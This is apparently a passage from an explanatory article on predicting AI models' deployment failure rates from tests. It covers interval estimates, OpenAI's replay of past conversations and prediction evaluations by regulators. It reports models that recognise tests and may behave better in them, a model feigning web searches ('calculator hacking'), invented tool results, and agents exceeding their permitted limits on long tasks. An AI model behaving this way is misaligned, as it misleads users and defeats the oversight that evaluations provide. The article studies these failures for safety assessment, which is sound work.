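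A deployer who doesn't know δ can still draw useful conclusions by stating a plausible range for it, even though a large enough shift can produce any failure rate. If the hospital believes that its odds of failure are between half and twice those in the tests, it can compute the interval for each δ in that range and use the lowest and highest limits, 0.05% and 40%. This wider interval has at least 95% coverage for any δ in the range if the original had 95% coverage without a shift.

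A deployer who thinks the shift is equally likely to go either way can treat δ as random and add its variance under the square root. If 95% of plausible shifts are between a halving and a doubling, that variance is 0.125, and the interval is 0.08% to 28%, hardly wider than before. This method is unsuitable if the deployer has reason to suspect one direction, so the first method is safer when a model may behave better in tests than in deployment.

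Working backwards from the decision is often easier. Suppose the hospital will deploy only if the one-sided limit is below 20%. The limit of 14% passes, but it would reach 20% if the odds in deployment were 1.5 times those in the tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, a single conflict between the model's goals and the user's had an effect of about that size. The hospital probably can't rule out a shift that small.

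Recognition rates help set the range. If a model recognised 41% of test runs as tests and never failed in those, but would otherwise have been equally likely to fail in any run, its failure rate in deployment would be 1.7 times the measured rate. If it recognised 99% of runs, the factor would be 100. These are extreme cases because they assume that recognition prevents every failure.

Measuring δ requires data from deployment. Six monitored deployments, with as many runs and as much variation as the six tests, would determine the odds ratio only to within a factor of nearly four in either direction.

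### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with an existing product can avoid much of this problem by testing the new model on requests people have already made to the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In its study, researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated grader (GPT-5 Thinking) labels each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses showing each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

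The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The results below use the April forecasts.

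### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the realised rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. Calculated from the published figures, the log-scale correlation with these rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change would have done almost as well by this measure.

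OpenAI tested that comparison formally, using a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, before the researchers corrected an error that favoured their method. They had copied one old rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

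The simulation did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate in 8 of those 11 categories. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

A fairer test is whether the simulation predicted the direction of a change. Among disallowed-content rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts was right in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of these were changes in extremist content, where Challenging Prompts had shown no failures for either model and so couldn't predict a direction. Over all 20 categories, the simulation's accuracy for changes of this size was 84%.

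The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The methods from earlier sections can turn these errors into a range for a future forecast. If the 20 categories are a sample, the ratio of realised to predicted rate has a 95% prediction interval of about 0.3 to 8. GPT-5.4's forecasts were too low on average, by a factor of about 1.5 (1.3 without calculator hacking), so the interval isn't centred on 1. This average error is a shift δ, which the developer could measure only after release. Calculator hacking had a ratio of 21, far outside the interval even though including it made the interval wider, so the errors don't follow a normal distribution on the log scale.

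### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the first replay and the real rates must come from the simulation, while any difference between the two replays must come from the conversations.

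The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer can measure this part of δ before release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.2. OpenAI also compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay instead of with real use, so any distortion that affects both equally cancels out.

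The replays also looked much less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The figure for replayed conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI.

In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. Forecasting a new model's behavior requires having it continue conversations written by an older model, and the new model may notice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text better than chance. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript looks depends partly on which model wrote it, and that regenerating up to nine of the last messages doesn't remove this effect.

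Newer data from coding agents are mixed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replays, while the rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. A judge shown the real and replayed versions side by side mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

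Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the study also tested forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is weak but above chance.

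### When replay can replace extrapolation

Replay is best when the new model will do the same job as the old one. If the hospital already uses an AI assistant, it can replay 1,000 of its own conversations with the new model. If 20 of them fail, the 95% interval for the odds of failure extends a factor of about 1.6 on either side of the estimate. Allowing for a further halving or doubling because replay is imperfect raises the factor to about 3, compared with 18 for the prediction from six other environments. Because the hospital is measuring its own environment instead of predicting it from others, it no longer needs τ².

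A developer's overall forecast doesn't give the hospital this advantage. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the model directly. The hospital's use would probably fall into one of those groups.

A hospital without an assistant has no conversations to replay. It could use logs from other hospitals, but it would need to treat those hospitals as a sample of environments, and the prediction interval would depend on τ² again.

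New tools and longer tasks cause the same difficulty for developers. When OpenAI introduced its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September 2026, it had to build new tests of long-running work. In one, the agent completes an initial task, several related tasks and a final task, each with different limits on what it may do. OpenAI reports that the agent exceeded those limits in 8.6% of samples with five related tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. That increase is a shift of about 1 on the log-odds scale, as large as τ in the invented example. OpenAI's replays regenerate a single response, so they can't show how behaviour changes over a longer sequence of tasks.

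Replaying conversations also can't measure very rare failures. If a kind of failure never appears in 700,000 replayed conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 230,000. OpenAI similarly says that its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, it would take about 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. OpenAI therefore presents replay as an addition to adversarial testing.

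### Leaving out one environment at a time

An evaluator with no deployment data can still check part of the method before release. The evaluator leaves out one tested environment, calculates a prediction interval from the other five, and checks whether it contains the measured rate in the one left out. The interval must account for sampling error in that measurement. The evaluator repeats this for each environment and counts the misses.

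A forecast from the other five environments puts environment 6's measured rate between 0.07% and 21%, and the actual rate is 6.0%. Forecasting environment 1 the same way gives an interval of 0.12% to 30%, and its actual rate is 0.4%. The measured rates for environments 2 through 5 also fall within their forecast intervals.

The check readily exposes a very bad method. If the evaluator instead predicts each environment's rate by pooling the runs from the other five and allowing only for sampling error, five of the six measured rates fall outside their intervals.

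Holding out each of the six environments in turn is a weak check of whether a prediction interval is right. Even if the six checks were independent, a method whose intervals contain the true result only 61% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all six. And the checks aren't independent, because any two of the intervals are based on five environments each and share four of them.

With six environments and negligible sampling error, there can be at most one miss. An environment falls outside its interval only if its squared distance from the mean of all six log-odds is more than about 3 times their sample variance. The six squared distances always add up to 5 times the sample variance, so no two can both be that large. If the true log-odds follow a normal distribution, the evaluator will see one miss 20% of the time and none otherwise.

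This makes it hard to detect a distribution that isn't normal. In the earlier example, a model has a particular tool in a tenth of environments. It fails in 30% of runs there and rarely elsewhere. The check detects this pattern if exactly one of the six environments has the tool, which happens 35% of the time. If two have it, each widens the interval for the other, so neither counts as a miss.

The evaluator can learn a little more by recording where each environment's result fell in its predicted distribution. Environment 6 was at about the 90th percentile and environment 1 at about the 8th. Over many environments, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. If several environments are variants of one scenario, the evaluator should leave them all out together. Otherwise the remaining variants make the prediction look better than it would be for a new scenario.

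Even a perfect result couldn't rule out a shift between the tests and deployment. If the model recognises all six environments as tests and behaves well in them, its results in each one will correctly predict its results in the others.

### Prediction evaluations

A stricter check uses environments that the forecaster didn't choose. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (GovAI, 2024) proposes "prediction evaluations". In the paper's main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model and submits the model's test results. The regulator then builds new tests of the same kind of task with a wider variety of inputs, and describes them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each test, and the regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

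A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

Chan acknowledges weaknesses in the idea. It might be simpler to run the wider set of tests and skip the predictions. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case the predictions wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Overestimating safety causes more harm than underestimating it, so it makes sense to penalise it more heavily, but this rewards developers for always predicting the worst. He suggests also judging the reasoning behind a prediction, or penalising developers who are consistently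 too pessimistic.

Asking for an interval instead of a yes or no would help with that last problem. The regulator also needs a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width, since an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. The standard interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. On the log-odds scale, the interval predicted for environment 6 from the other five environments has a score of 6.0. The interval obtained by pooling has a score of 33 because, although it is narrow, the result falls far outside it.

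With 20 new environments, the regulator could also estimate what share of the population the developer's interval contains, which average coverage doesn't show. Suppose the regulator rejects any interval that misses four or more of the 20. If the new environments are a random sample and sampling error is negligible, an interval that contains 95% of environments has a 1.6% chance of rejection, and one that contains only 80% has a 59% chance. Six new environments are far too few for such a rule.

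The regulator's environments are still tests, and a model may recognise them as easily as it recognises the developer's. Only results from real use can show the full difference between testing and deployment, so a developer should publish its forecasts before release, keep its measurement method fixed, and then report how the forecasts compare with the observed rates. OpenAI didn't make this comparison for GPT-5.5. It says it had changed its simulation too much since publishing the forecasts for the comparison to be fair, and that it will prioritise this comparison in future.
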